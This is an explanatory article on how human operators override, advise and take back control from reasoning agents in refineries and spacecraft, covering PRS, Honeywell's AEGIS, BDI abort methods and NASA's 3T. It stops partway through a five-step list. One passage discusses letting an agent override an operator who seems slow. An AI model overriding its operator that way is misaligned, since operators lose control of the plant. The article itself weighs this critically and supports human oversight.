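# Human override and explanation in autonomous supervisory control

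## Supervisory control and the agent that reasons

In supervisory control of a plant or machine, a person sets goals for automation, monitors it and intervenes, while the automation handles moment-to-moment control. Refineries, power stations, aircraft and spacecraft work this way to some degree. The person, called the operator, is responsible for the running process and usually sits in a control room. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), a workshop report for the US National Research Council, traces the name to an analogy between the computer and office staff, who turn a supervisor's general directives into detailed actions and report back a summary of the results.

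Their strict definition requires the computer to close a control loop by itself. It reads sensors, acts on the process and reads the sensors again, with only blanket authorization from the operator. Their smallest example is a lift attendant who sees a passenger coming and presses "door open", which stops and reverses the automatic closing. Even this is an override, because it is an operator act that cancels, blocks, replaces or reverses what the automation is doing or is about to do. It causes no trouble because the relays behind the button have no plan that it could disrupt.

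Sheridan and Hennessy divide the operator's work into a cycle of five steps. They call the second step "instructing", which Sheridan (1984) calls "teach" in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*.

1. Plan: decide what the computer should control automatically, and when to shut down.
2. Teach: program those plans into the computer, including when to stop a task.
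3. Monitor: watch the automatic operation and make small adjustments.
4. Intervene: break into the automatic loop to stop one task and start another, or to handle an emergency by hand.
5. Learn: take from experience whatever will improve the next plan.

Monitoring and adjusting form a tight loop, an intervention sends the operator back to teaching after a longer delay, and learning feeds planning at long intervals. Sheridan's list also includes discovering that the automation has failed or finished, which comes between monitoring and intervening. Listing this step separately from monitoring is useful because an operator who misses a failure won't intervene.

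### A cracking unit and its layers

A refinery's fluidized catalytic cracking unit turns heavy, low-value hydrocarbons into gasoline, diesel and other light products. CSB (2022), the US Chemical Safety Board's investigation of an explosion at the Husky refinery in Superior, Wisconsin, describes how such a unit works. Liquid feed enters the bottom of a tall pipe, the riser, where it meets hot catalyst powder, vaporizes, and cracks into smaller molecules in the roughly two seconds it takes to reach the top. Cyclones then separate the vapor from the powder. The reaction leaves coke, a carbon-rich solid, on the catalyst, so the powder drops through a slide valve into a second vessel, the regenerator, where air burns the coke off at about 1300 to 1350 degrees Fahrenheit. The clean, hot catalyst then returns to the riser through another slide valve.

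One vessel holds flammable vapour, the other holds air, and catalyst flows between them continuously. The slide valves cannot seal the vessels off from each other because they need clearances that leak slightly even when the valves are new and fully closed. In normal operation, only a tightly controlled pressure balance keeps the vapour and air apart. At Superior, the regenerator typically ran about 3 pounds per square inch above the reactor. The explosion there happened in 2018, while the refinery was shutting the unit down for planned maintenance. CSB's *Final Report into 2018 Husky Superior Refinery Explosion and Asphalt Fire* reports 36 injured workers and roughly $550 million in damage to the site.

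The control of such a unit comes in layers, which Musliner and Krebsbach (1999), in *Adjustable Autonomy in Procedural Control for Refineries*, set out from the point of view of two Honeywell researchers. At the bottom are control loops. Each one tries to hold a measured value at its setpoint, the target value. One loop connects a temperature sensor in the riser to the slide valve for hot catalyst: when the temperature drops, the valve opens further and more hot catalyst flows in. The usual rule for such a loop is PID control (proportional, integral, derivative). If $e(t)$ is the setpoint minus the measured value, the controller's output is

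$$u(t) = K_p\,e(t) + K_i \int_0^t e(s)\,ds + K_d\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}$$

so that the correction depends on the present error, on the error accumulated so far and on how fast the error is changing. Engineers choose the three constants for each loop.

The distributed control system is the plant-wide computer system that runs the thousands of these loops in a refinery and shows the operator their values. A typical cracking unit has about a thousand points that the system can read and a few hundred that it can write to. Engineers also program the system to raise an alarm when a value falls below a minimum, rises above a maximum, or changes too quickly. Advanced process control is optimising software that sits above the loops and uses mathematical models of many variables at once to adjust setpoints together during normal operation.

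The safety instrumented system is independent protective logic that forces the plant towards a safe state when a limit is crossed. Nuclear plants have long had comparable safeguards. Sheridan and Hennessy describe electronically triggered systems that insert boron rods or inject high-pressure coolant when an abnormality is extreme. The operator takes the follow-up actions and handles less threatening failures alone.

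A refinery operator supervises the whole control system. According to Musliner and Krebsbach, the operator can use it to change a setpoint, set an output value by hand, or turn an advanced control module on or off. Each of these actions changes a number or a switch. The reasoning that connects them (this pump has failed, so start that one, and only then open the valve) stays in the operator's head and in the written procedures.

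### Abnormal situations and alarm floods

An abnormal situation is a disturbance that basic control cannot correct, so a person or another program has to act. According to Musliner and Krebsbach, even a minor incident may trigger dozens of alarms and require anything from a single action to hundreds over an extended period. A major one may cause an alarm flood, in which hundreds of alarms go off within a few seconds, messages scroll past, panels fill with red lights and klaxons sound. Operators in that position often misdiagnose the fault and take the wrong action.

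Musliner and Krebsbach say that badly handled abnormal situations cost the petrochemical industry alone at least $20 billion a year. They give no derivation, and Honeywell sells control systems, so the figure is reliable to an order of magnitude at most. The 1989 explosion they cite at a US petrochemical plant, which cost $1.6 billion, is an extreme case.

Advanced process control is little use in an abnormal situation because its models describe normal operation. Operators rely on standard operating procedures, which can run to dozens of pages and have many branches because nobody knows the exact state of the plant for certain. Some procedures cover a very general condition, such as a loss of air pressure somewhere in the plant. Others cover a particular machine, such as an air compressor that has shut down, or a particular part, such as a broken driveshaft in that compressor's oil pump.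 Choosing the right procedure is therefore a large share of the work, and operators have to do it during the flood of alarms.

### What a reasoning agent adds

A reasoning agent is software that takes over some of that choosing. It selects goals or procedures based on what it has recorded about the process, then acts on them. The most important design for process control is the belief-desire-intention agent, which stores its beliefs, goals and intentions as separate, readable data structures. A "belief" is a stored statement such as "valve 1 is closed", a "desire" or goal is a state to bring about, and an "intention" is a plan the agent has adopted but not yet finished.

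Engineers write the plans in advance and keep them in a library. Each plan has a trigger, which says what kind of event it responds to; a context condition, which says what must hold for it to be appropriate; and a body of steps, which may be actions, changes to the stored beliefs, or further goals. De Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan, in *BDI Agent Architectures*, a survey of the field, give the cycle that uses them:

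1. The agent collects new events, such as sensor readings, goals from outside and subgoals from the previous round, and updates its beliefs.
2. It looks for applicable plans: those whose trigger matches an event and whose context condition holds under the current beliefs.
3. It chooses one. A plan for an outside event starts a new intention, while a plan for a subgoal goes on top of the intention that produced the subgoal.
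4. It executes one step of one intention, and the cycle starts again.

That last step is small, which matters to an operator because the agent checks for events between the steps of a procedure instead of only after finishing it. An operator's command can be one of those events.

Georgeff and Ingrand, in *Monitoring and Control of Spacecraft Systems Using Procedural Reasoning*, applied an agent of this kind to the space shuttle's reaction control system, the small thrusters that control the craft's attitude. A regulator reduces the pressure of helium from about 3000 psi to about 245 psi, and the helium then pushes propellant out of the tanks. If the regulator on line A fails, pressure climbs past 300 psi and sets off an alarm, which is the event. The alarm triggers a plan whose first step is to get a pressure reading to confirm the problem. The confirmed overpressure is a new belief, and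 it triggers another plan, whose steps include closing the valves on both helium lines. Line B's valve is already closed, so that goal needs no action. The agent concludes that regulator A has failed and opens line B. It must then return control of the valve to the onboard computers, but they would shut it again while the pressure is above 300 psi, so the agent suspends this intention until the pressure falls and does other work in the meantime.

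The order in which the agent does its tasks can matter as much as the plan it chooses. In another of Georgeff and Ingrand's cases, a pressure sensor sticks at 170 psi while its twin correctly reads 245. If the agent answered a request for the tank pressure immediately, it would average the two readings and report 207. Georgeff and Ingrand therefore wrote a "metalevel" procedure, a plan about plans, that puts checks on suspect sensors ahead of everything else. The agent then discards the bad reading, reports 245, and finds that the low-pressure alarm was false.

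The agent in these cases could not move a valve itself, so it asked an astronaut to turn a switch and then waited for the position indicator to confirm the change. An astronaut who disagreed could have overridden the agent by leaving the switch alone. Overriding an agent gets harder once it can move the valves itself.

### The Procedural Reasoning System

Georgeff and Ingrand's agent was the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), which Michael Georgeff, Amy Lansky and later François Félix Ingrand developed at the research institute SRI International. The belief-desire-intention design descends from PRS and from the philosopher Michael Bratman's 1987 work on practical reasoning. Bratman separated deciding what to bring about from deciding how to do it, and the agent's goals and plans keep roughly that division.

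The project began as work for NASA. *Development of an Expert System for Representing Procedural Knowledge* (Georgeff and Lansky, 1985), the final report on its first phase, calls the software a "procedural expert system". The main application is the one discussed above, malfunctions in the shuttle's thrusters. The shuttle already had written malfunction procedures, but following them put acute demands on the crew and required a great deal of ground support, and NASA was planning more flights.

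The next application was a mobile robot. Georgeff and Lansky (1987), in *Reactive Reasoning and Planning*, stress that the system represents the robot's beliefs, desires and intentions explicitly so that it can reason about them. Ingrand, Georgeff and Rao (1992), in *An architecture for real-time reasoning and system control*, also list applications to a telecommunications network, a surveillance aircraft and air traffic management. They single out the shuttle and telecommunications work as relevant to the process industries. Honeywell later used PRS for the core of its AEGIS refinery agent.

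Georgeff and Ingrand call their experiments a severe and positive test, but they ran them on a thruster simulator they had built for the purpose, and they say that critical research problems had to be solved before anyone could rely on the system in space. The shuttle work is good evidence that the design can represent real emergency procedures and handle several at once, but not that it would operate safely in flight.

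### Overriding, advising and asking why

Georgeff and Lansky open their 1985 report by criticizing the automatic test equipment that the military used to find faults in complex hardware. Technicians could not guide the diagnosis with advice, and when the equipment failed to isolate a fault, it did not explain why. They argue that ordinary programming makes such explanations hard to provide. If a user asks why a program is calling Procedure 1.7, the best available answer is that Procedure 1.4 requires it whenever tank pressure is high. The user still does not know what Procedure 1.7 is for, and so cannot sensibly approve or revise it. PRS plans label each step with its goal, such as returning tank pressure to normal, so the user can judge the goal and the agent can use any other procedure that achieves it.

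An operator may want to override such an agent, advise it, or ask it for an explanation. For example, an agent in charge of a cracking unit's air supply may be about to start the auxiliary blower when the operator knows that mechanics had that blower open that morning. The operator can override the agent by cancelling the start. The operator can also advise the agent that, for the rest of the shift, it should reduce the feed before resorting to that blower. This advice shapes the agent's later decisions but still leaves the agent to act. The operator can also ask why the agent chose the blower, which changes nothing in the plant.

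None of these can replace the others. Cancelling the start leaves the goal of restoring air flow in place, so the agent may well choose the same plan again if it is still applicable on the next cycle. Advice about the rest of the shift may come too late to stop a blower that is already turning. A good answer to "why?" may make both the cancellation and the advice unnecessary, or it may show that the agent is relying on a sensor the operator knows is broken, in which case the sensor needs attention.

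### Why designers keep the operator

The usual reason for keeping a human operator, even though a system without one would be simpler, is that designers cannot foresee every event. Georgeff and Lansky estimate that in about 10 to 20 percent of cases, none of the shuttle's malfunction procedures is appropriate. Controllers, engineers and astronauts then have to devise a test from first principles, which no automatic reasoning system could do in 1985. Sheridan and Hennessy report a similar view from the same period, that a person does far better than any computer-based optimal controller in non-routine circumstances, partly because nobody can write down the equations and the criteria for success in advance.

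These judgments about what computers can do are some forty years old and should not carry much weight now. The 10 to 20 percent is also a rough estimate for one spacecraft. But part of the argument holds however capable the machine is, because a plan library contains only what somebody thought to put in it. A PRS-style agent can combine its plans in ways that nobody wrote out, which reduces this limitation, but it still works from the triggers and conditions that its engineers supplied. Some parts of a plant are also outside the agent's control. Musliner and Krebsbach mention valves with no automatic controller, which someone in the field has to close by hand, and functions that plant engineers choose not to give the agent.

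Operators are kept to handle unforeseen events, but such an event is quite likely to set off hundreds of alarms in a few seconds, just when the operator's situation awareness (the grasp of what the process is doing, why, and what it will do next) is at its worst. The operator can help only to the extent that they can still tell what is happening, including what the agent is doing about it.

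## How an operator overrides the agent

Plants often install important pumps in pairs, with a duty pump that normally runs and a standby pump that can replace it. Suppose a duty pump fails and a reasoning agent starts a three-step procedure to notify the affected staff, start the standby pump and then adjust the valves. The agent can send all of these commands itself. The operator may want to stop the whole procedure, or may object only to the upcoming valve adjustment.

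Musliner and Krebsbach use the example of a failed pump to explain how operators share work with AEGIS (the Abnormal Event Guidance and Information System), the Honeywell refinery agent built on PRS. *Managing Abnormal Situations II* (Bullemer, Cochran and colleagues, 1997) describes the project behind it. Honeywell led a consortium that included the US operations of seven large petrochemical companies, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology awarded it a $16.6 million agreement in 1994 to show that this kind of decision support was technically feasible.

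AEGIS has six roles: estimating the state of the plant, setting goals, planning, executing plans, communicating with staff and monitoring its own performance. A single PRS program sets goals, plans and executes. Musliner and Krebsbach combined these three roles because failures and changing conditions affect all of them, and separate programs would have had to exchange an overwhelming amount of information. An override is one of those changes. When an operator cancels or takes over part of a plan, the display program writes the change into the PRS database, and the agent takes it into account from then on.

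### Responsibility and authorization

AEGIS keeps two records for every procedure and action that it currently intends. Responsibility records who is to carry out the step, the agent or the operator. Authorization records whether the agent has permission to carry out a step for which it is responsible. For a step $s$, the rule is

$$\text{the agent executes } s \iff R(s)=\text{agent} \;\text{ and }\; A(s)=\text{yes}$$

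If the agent has responsibility without authorization, it displays an "OK?" icon and waits. If the operator has responsibility, the agent does not try to execute the step, even if it has permission.

The procedures are nested. "Respond to the failed pump" is a procedure, and so is each of its three steps. Adjusting the valves may itself involve many separate actions. The agent needs both responsibility and authorization to break a high-level procedure into its parts, just as it does to move a valve. The operator can therefore hold back the entire response or only the adjustment of a single valve.

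If we count only who is responsible for each of the three steps, the operator and the agent can divide them in $2^3 = 8$ ways. Musliner and Krebsbach call this "combinatorial" adjustable autonomy, meaning that the agent can do any combination of the tasks it is capable of while the operator does the rest. In practice there are fewer combinations, since only the agent can do some jobs, such as updating its own internal models.

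The operator views all this through a display called GPEView. When a step deep in the hierarchy is waiting for approval or for the operator to act, GPEView also shows the prompt on every procedure above it. An operator who has only "respond to the failed pump" on the screen can therefore see that a step inside it is waiting. This is useful in an alarm flood, when nobody has time to open every procedure.

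Most procedures need the operator's approval, but the engineer who writes them can pre-authorize some. Musliner and Krebsbach give the example of procedures that are well tested and time-critical. Both conditions make sense, because asking does little harm when a procedure isn't urgent, and a person should look first at one that hasn't been properly tested. Krebsbach and Musliner's *A Refinery Immobot for Abnormal Situation Management* adds a third category, actions that AEGIS may never take.

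Bullemer and colleagues describe a design in which operators can authorize, command, forbid or halt individual plans, but only if plant management has given them that right. The 1999 prototype was cruder. It distinguished itself from "users" but could not distinguish one user from another.

Musliner and Krebsbach do not say whether approving a procedure also approves everything beneath it. PRS chooses a method for each goal only when it reaches that goal, so an operator who approves the pump response at the top does so before the agent has chosen all the methods it will use. Comments written by the procedure's author give the operator a partial view of what is coming. If the approval covers everything beneath the procedure, the operator accepts some methods unseen. If it doesn't, a single pump failure could produce a long series of prompts at a very bad time.

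### From refusing approval to shutting the agent off

The mildest override is to refuse approval. According to Krebsbach and Musliner, the procedure then fails and AEGIS looks for another way to achieve the same goal, which may need its own approval. For example, if the operator refuses to let the agent start the standby pump, the agent might propose reducing the feed instead. AEGIS is also supposed to tell the operator when it has run out of alternatives. The procedure fails whenever authorization does not arrive, so an operator who is too busy to answer may have the same effect on the agent as one who deliberately refuses.

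An operator can also cancel a plan before it starts, without waiting for a prompt. The operator may have little time to do this if the plan is pre-authorized, because the agent immediately takes any step for which it has both responsibility and authorization. *Aborting Tasks in BDI Agents* (Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues, 2007) distinguishes between cancelling a plan and cancelling the task it was meant to achieve. If the operator cancels only the plan, the agent may try another plan for the same task, but it stops trying if the operator cancels the task.

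In the pump example, an operator who distrusts the standby pump should cancel the plan to start it but keep the goal of restoring flow, because the process still needs flow. An operator who knows the unit is about to shut down should cancel the goal itself. Krebsbach and Musliner wanted AEGIS to accept both kinds of cancellation, so that people could step in where the agent lacked the knowledge it needed. They say they had implemented only part of the shared awareness this requires.

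Interrupting a plan that has already started is harder. The standby pump may be running with half of the valves in their new positions, and if the agent simply forgets the plan, the plant stays like that. Thangarajah and colleagues therefore let programmers attach an "abort-method" to each plan, a piece of clean-up code that runs when someone aborts it. The agent aborts a plan in this order:

1. It aborts every subtask of the plan that is still running, and each of those runs its own clean-up.
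2. Once no subtasks are running, it runs the clean-up for the plan itself.
3. It reports a plan failure to the task above, which may then choose a different plan unless the operator has aborted that task as well.

The clean-up takes further actions that lead to a stable, known state. It doesn't reverse the plan, because actions in the world often can't be undone, and trying to undo them may cause new trouble. Thangarajah and colleagues give the example of an office assistant handling a conference paper. When the author drops out of the conference, the assistant has to withdraw a clearance request it has already sent to her manager. Bullemer and colleagues expected something similar in a refinery, where abandoning a plan might mean restarting equipment that the plan had halted.

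For a plant, the weak point in this scheme is its assumption that clean-up never fails, which Thangarajah and colleagues admit is unrealistic. If a clean-up method does fail, their agent stops executing it, and the programmer has to supply any more sophisticated response. For example, a valve could jam during clean-up, and the operator would need to know about it. The clean-up code is also optional, so an agent without it could leave the pump and valves as they were when the task was interrupted. An operator who only wants to pause a task needs a different mechanism that keeps the task for later. Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues (2008) later investigated this in *Suspending and Resuming Tasks in BDI Agents*.

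An operator may agree with most of a plan and still want to do one step by hand. Krebsbach and Musliner (1998), in *Applying a Procedural and Reactive Approach to Abnormal Situations in Refinery Control*, give a good reason why. A simple written procedure for losing combustion air in a cracking unit includes these steps:

- cut the riser temperature to 930 degrees Fahrenheit;
- eliminate all residual feed and all slurry feed;
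- cut the main feed to 20,000 barrels a day;
- add pure oxygen, up to 30 percent enrichment.

Eliminating the smaller feeds lets a novice concentrate on the main one. But experienced operators said in interviews that they would generally leave in some of the residual feed, because it produces more coke and so keeps the riser hotter. This is still safe and preserves more production. Such an operator accepts the rest of the procedure, and can take over the feed step while the agent carries out the others.

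The operator takes over a whole task in the same way, but takes responsibility at the top of the hierarchy. The agent then sends none of the commands in that procedure, though it continues any unrelated work. It may also keep monitoring the task. AEGIS can leave less important actions entirely to the operator, but for critical ones the engineer can add functions that check whether the actions are producing the intended result.

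Shutting the agent off also ends the checking. Krebsbach and Musliner describe advanced process control as an all-or-nothing choice in which the operator takes no part in the functions it controls while it is on, and is in charge of everything once it is off. Shutting off an agent in the middle of the pump response would leave the operator in a similar position. The basic control loops and the safety instrumented system would still be working, but nothing would finish the procedure, clean up after it or check whether the standby pump had restored the flow. An operator with hundreds of alarms on the screen would have to work out which steps the agent had already done. The smaller overrides are valuable mainly because they reduce the need to shut the agent off.

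### Taking over the valves only

In the failed pump example, the engineer might have pre-authorized the notification but left the other two steps for approval. The agent has sent its messages and is displaying prompts for the standby pump and the valves. The operator takes responsibility for the valves and separately approves the pump start. These authorizations are illustrative, but the states follow from the AEGIS rules.

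| Procedure or step | Before the operator acts | Afterwards | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respond to the failed pump | Agent responsible, authorized | Unchanged | Keeps the overall response active |
| Notify affected staff | Agent responsible, pre-authorized, done | Unchanged | Nothing further |
| Start the standby pump | Agent responsible, awaiting approval | Agent responsible, authorized | Sends the start command and can check for flow |
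| Adjust the valves | Agent responsible, awaiting approval | Operator responsible | Sends no valve commands; may monitor the result |

If the operator had taken over the valves but ignored the other prompt, the agent would still be waiting for approval to start the pump. The top-level procedure still has an icon because one of its steps is now waiting for the operator to act.

Krebsbach and Musliner note that written procedures are almost always sequential because an operator can concentrate on only one thing at a time, and that few of the tasks they analysed had to be done in series. The agent is faster than a person at some of this work because it can notify staff, start a pump and move valves at the same time. But once a person takes over the valves, any later step that depends on the valves has to wait for that person.

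The right action in a plant depends on timing. If the operator is slow to operate the valves, the agent's remaining steps may no longer suit the plant. Musliner and Krebsbach discuss this problem under the heading "Trusting the User" and recommend pre-authorized monitoring functions, which compare the progress of the operator and the plant with the rate the procedure requires. If the step is falling behind, AEGIS can remind the operator, switch to an entirely new plan or, if it has prior authorization, override the operator.

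There is a case for letting the agent override the operator. Bullemer and colleagues point out that people under stress omit steps, do them in the wrong order and enter wrong values, and an operator in an alarm flood may forget having taken manual control of the valves. But the agent works only from recorded data. In that data, an operator who is deliberately holding a valve shut because a field operator has reported a leak looks much like one who has forgotten it, and a valve that someone has moved by hand may look untouched. Bullemer and colleagues' design partly addresses this by letting operators report the status of manual actions that the system can't observe, but reporting adds to a busy operator's work.

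A mistaken reminder wastes a few seconds, but a mistaken override can have the agent and the operator working against each other on the same valve. That seems a good reason to use reminders widely and reserve the power to override for a few procedures where delay is clearly worse than a wrong move. Musliner and Krebsbach don't give an example of a procedure with this power or say what happens if the operator tries to take back control of the step.

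### How far Honeywell tested AEGIS

The published tests of AEGIS took place on simulators. Bullemer and colleagues report testing the first prototype in 22 scenarios on a simulated refinery unit. A process value changed by up to 15 percent of its range, over a minute in the fast scenarios and an hour in the slow ones. AEGIS consistently identified the problems, and on average it caught the slow ones before the value had drifted 5 percent of scale. These tests covered only diagnosis, and in 1997 the project had not yet integrated planning and response.

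The planning and execution part came next. Musliner and Krebsbach say their prototype could handle a variety of failures in a cracking unit's air feed, as modeled by a high-fidelity simulator that refineries use to train staff. They also say it had less knowledge than "even a rookie" operator. They use the failed pump to illustrate how the hierarchy works, and do not present it as a test case. They mention limited field tests in actual refineries as current work but give no results.

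The tests also did not measure how operators used the prompts, cancellations and takeovers. Industry participants who saw demonstrations were enthusiastic, and plant personnel singled out the automatic monitoring of earlier actions as one of the most useful features. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since watching a demonstration is very different from handling an alarm flood. AEGIS shows that engineers can build step-by-step sharing of control and run it on a realistic plant model, but these tests did not address whether operators can manage it under pressure.

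### The order in which commands take effect

Responsibility and authorization settle whether the agent or the operator may send a command. The command then has to pass through the plant's other layers of control, and they may change it or discard it. Vyas and Mercangöz (2026), in *OperAItor*, set out the order for a simulated chemical plant that they built to test language-model agents. Each controlled input, such as the rate of fresh feed, has four successive values:

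1. The regulatory request $u^{\text{BPCS}}$ is what the basic control loops call for, given their setpoints and measurements.
2. The supervisory request $u^{\text{sup}}$ takes into account $a$, a permitted change from above the loops, such as a new production rate or the start of a standby pump.
3. The protected command $u^{\text{SIS}}$ is the value after the safety logic has applied any active interlocks, $q$. An interlock is a single rule within that logic.
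4. The plant input $u^{\text{act}}$ is what the equipment actually delivers, given its faults, $f$.

As a chain of functions, this is

$$u^{\text{sup}} = \mathcal{A}_{\text{sup}}(u^{\text{BPCS}}, a), \qquad u^{\text{SIS}} = \mathcal{A}_{\text{SIS}}(u^{\text{sup}}, q), \qquad u^{\text{act}} = \mathcal{F}(u^{\text{SIS}}, f)$$

or, in a single line,

$$u^{\text{act}} = \mathcal{F}\Big(\mathcal{A}_{\text{SIS}}\big(\mathcal{A}_{\text{sup}}(u^{\text{BPCS}}, a),\, q\big),\, f\Big)$$

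The request $a$ is in the innermost function, and each function further out can discard what it receives. Suppose an active interlock forces an input to a fixed value $c$. Then

$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{SIS}}(u, q) = c \quad \text{for every } u$$

and so $u^{\text{SIS}} = c$ whatever the value of $a$. It makes no difference whether $a$ came from the agent or the operator, because the source of the request does not appear in the function. Taking over from the agent gives an operator control of $a$ and nothing beyond it.

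The simulated plant has an interlock that stops the fresh feed and the heating when the liquid in the reactor reaches 72 kilomoles. While the interlock is active, the feed is zero whether the request is for the normal 100 kilomoles an hour or for 50. The interlock is latched, so it stays active after the level drops below 72. To restore the feed, someone has to wait until the level is below 68.4 and then request a reset.

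The same chain shows when starting a standby pump will restore the feed. If the duty pump has tripped, the fault is in $f$, and starting the standby pump brings back the flow. If the high-level interlock has also stopped the feed, a second healthy pump will not restore it. Another interlock limits the feed to 40 percent instead of stopping it. If that works as a cap, the function is $\min(u, 0.4\,u_{\max})$, and a request can lower the feed below the limit but cannot raise it above.

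All this depends on $a$ being unable to alter the safety logic. Vyas and Mercangöz prevent their agents from changing the trip thresholds, suppressing the protective calculations or bypassing the resulting commands. Their interlocks also use the true state of the simulated process, so a faulty sensor that affects the control loops does not affect the safety logic. A real safety system has to rely on its own sensors, which can also fail.

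The safety logic cannot overcome broken equipment either. One simulated fault restricts a hydrogen vent valve to 20 percent of its opening. An interlock can command the valve to open fully, but $\mathcal{F}$ will still deliver 20 percent, so overriding the agent or the operator does not help.

### Taxonomies of authority modes

Recent work on agents that control robots sorts human authority into modes. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, propose a layer of software between the agent and the machine that checks every action and supports five of them:

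- Approval-required: a person confirms an action before it starts.
- Approval-on-escalation: a person decides only in high-risk situations.
- Interrupt-enabled: a person can pause or stop the action at any time.
- Takeover-enabled: a person can assume direct control.
- Review-only: a person inspects what happened afterwards.

These are standing permissions, whereas an override is a single act. A refinery would probably use several of these permissions at once. In the pump example, an engineer might choose review-only for the notification, approval-required for the pump start and takeover-enabled for the valves. Review-only permits no override, because the action is finished before anyone reviews it.

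Because AEGIS already had close equivalents of approval and takeover, escalation is the more interesting addition. In AEGIS, an engineer decides in advance whether a procedure needs approval, so a given pump start always prompts the operator or never does, unless someone changes the setting. Qin and colleagues' method checks each request against current conditions, then allows it, modifies it, denies it or escalates it to a person. A plant could likewise allow routine pump starts but refer a start to the operator while mechanics are working on that pump. This should reduce prompts, provided the rules recognise the risky cases.

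The option to modify a request is also useful, because approving and refusing are often both wrong. Qin and colleagues give the example of a robot that may go ahead with a task near people, but only at a lower speed and with less force. The design that Bullemer and colleagues described in 1997 similarly let refinery operators change individual actions in a plan or their order.

Once an action is under way, the layer can let it continue, pause it, stop it, roll it back or hand it over to a person. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that a program can't cancel a physical change, so rollback has to actively restore a safe state. In practice, this resembles the clean-up methods in Thangarajah and colleagues' agents.

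The evidence for this scheme comes from simulation. Qin and colleagues report that their layer intercepted 96.2 percent of unauthorized actions across 1,000 randomized trials. When conditions drifted during execution, it cut the rate at which unsafe actions continued from 100 percent to 22.2 percent. These figures measure the automatic checks and give little indication of how well people would use the five modes. Qin and colleagues also compare their framework with six earlier approaches and rate none of them as fully supporting human override. However, they did the scoring themselves, and the comparison leaves out AEGIS, which by 1999 let an operator approve a plan, cancel it or take over part of it.

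## What the agent does during an override and when control returns

When an operator takes over the valves in the pump response, the agent stops sending valve commands but can keep reading the flow meters. In *Adjustable Autonomy Testbed*, a set of NASA slides on life-support control, Malin and Schreckenghost (2001) make it an operating principle that the autonomous system should run continuously, even when a human is in control. It can then warn the operator of problems during manual control, and it has less to catch up on afterwards.

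NASA's Johnson Space Center applied the principle in a control architecture called 3T, named for its three tiers. The center used it for robots and later for equipment that recycles air and water.

- The planner works out which tasks will achieve the goals, and when to do them.
- The sequencer picks a procedure for each task from a library, according to the current situation, and breaks it into single actions. This is roughly the job that PRS does in a refinery.
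- The skill manager carries out those actions through small programs, called skills, that read the sensors and drive the equipment.

In *Traded Control with Autonomous Robots as Mixed Initiative Interaction*, Kortenkamp, Bonasso and colleagues describe a lowest tier that separates the skills that act on the world ("blocks") from the skills that watch it ("events"). They regard this separation as especially important for sharing control with a person, because the events can keep running while the person acts.

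### Watching a step that the operator has taken over

A procedure needs very little change when a person takes over one of its steps. *Intelligent Control of A Water Recovery System* (Bonasso, Kortenkamp and Thronesbery, 2003) includes the code that turns a valve in a NASA water recycler. The code contains a test for success (the measured position matches the requested one), a time limit and a method. The method switches on the skill that turns the valve, waits for the event that reports the new position, and switches the skill off. If an operator turns the valve instead, the agent can skip the command and keep everything else. The robot software that Kortenkamp and colleagues describe similarly follows a person's actions with essentially the same sensing events that it uses for its own.

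In one example from a simulated space station, a user wants the robot's left arm to pick up a light but commands the right arm by mistake, and it grabs a fire extinguisher. The agent is waiting for the left arm to grasp something, so it doesn't mark the step as done, which keeps a false entry out of its records. The user, not the agent, notices the mistake and commands the left arm, and the agent goes on to the next step.

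The time limit needs as much thought as the success test. In the water recycler, the project chose pumps without speed feedback to meet budget and pressure requirements, and one pressure sensor served eight tubes, so the agent couldn't confirm a pump command for three to five minutes. A one-minute limit would have made every pump start look like a failure. For a manual step, the limit has to cover both the time the operator needs and the time the process takes to respond, or the agent will send reminders to someone who has already done the job.

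If the limit passes and the step really is late, the agent can remind the operator or change its plan, as in AEGIS. Often only the later steps need to change. Suppose the agent planned to restore the full feed rate once the operator had opened the valves, but the flow has reached only 60 percent of normal. The agent could hold the feed at 60 percent for now.

Some manual steps have no sensor of their own. If a person has to use a manual switch because the electrical control is disabled, Kortenkamp and colleagues suggest that the robot could watch through a camera. In *Augmenting Automated Control Software to Interact with Multiple Humans* (Martin, Schreckenghost and Bonasso, 2004), the agent instead requests the action and waits for the person to report that it is done, because manually operated devices rarely send data to a computer. The report can be mistaken, so it is worth checking against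 an indirect measurement, such as the flow downstream of a hand valve.

The agent should also keep estimating conditions that it cannot measure directly. Malin and Schreckenghost connected 3T to Livingstone, a NASA program that compares a model's predictions with sensor readings. In one example, the agent commands a heat exchanger to turn on, but the air passing through it gets no cooler, so Livingstone infers that the exchanger is off. The agent then asks a person to turn it back on. If the air blower stops unexpectedly, the agent restarts it without asking.

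That automatic restart could be dangerous if an operator had stopped the blower on purpose, so an agent that keeps estimating during an override needs to know which changes the operator made. In Malin and Schreckenghost's simulation, people's remaining jobs include telling the system the heat exchanger's state.

### The problem of traded control

In traded control, a robot does most of its work alone, but a person sometimes takes complete control to do a difficult subtask or get the robot out of danger. The person then gives control back. Kortenkamp and colleagues wrote in 1997 that the main difficulty is that the robot does not then know what state the world is in or which parts of the task are done. The person may have forgotten to secure a fastener that the robot's next move depends on. Smaller changes, such as a tool left at a slightly different angle, are probably more common.

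A refinery agent has the same problem. An outdated belief such as "the bypass valve is closed" can make the wrong plan applicable, and the error will not be visible until the plan acts on the plant.

Watching the operator's step helps, but the operator may also have changed something outside that step. In the space station example, the agent was waiting for the left arm, but because of the mistake, the right arm was holding an extinguisher. Kortenkamp and colleagues had prepared for this by adding a scan to the procedure, so the robot also looks at its other arms whenever a person does the grasping. The scan found the extinguisher, and the user could then tell the robot to put it away. Such a scan only works for mistakes the designer has foreseen.

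### Bringing the agent up to date

The NASA papers describe parts of the repair, and the structure of a belief-desire-intention agent suggests the rest. Suppose the operator hands back the valves in the pump response after twenty minutes. In that time the operator has opened the standby pump's discharge valve, as the procedure required. The operator has also partly opened a hand-operated bypass, which returns some of the flow to the supply tank and has no position sensor. The agent can catch up in five steps:

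1. Re-read the state. The sensors show that the pump is running, the discharge valve is open and the flow to the unit is 80 percent of normal.
2. Drop goals that are already met. The discharge valve is open, so the agent removes that goal and sends no command.
3. Retract beliefs that no longer hold. "The discharge valve is closed" has to go. "The bypass is closed" is now doubtful, because a healthy pump should deliver the full flow if the bypass is shut.
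4. Check the preconditions of suspended plans. A plan to restore the normal feed rate needs full flow, so it cannot resume yet.
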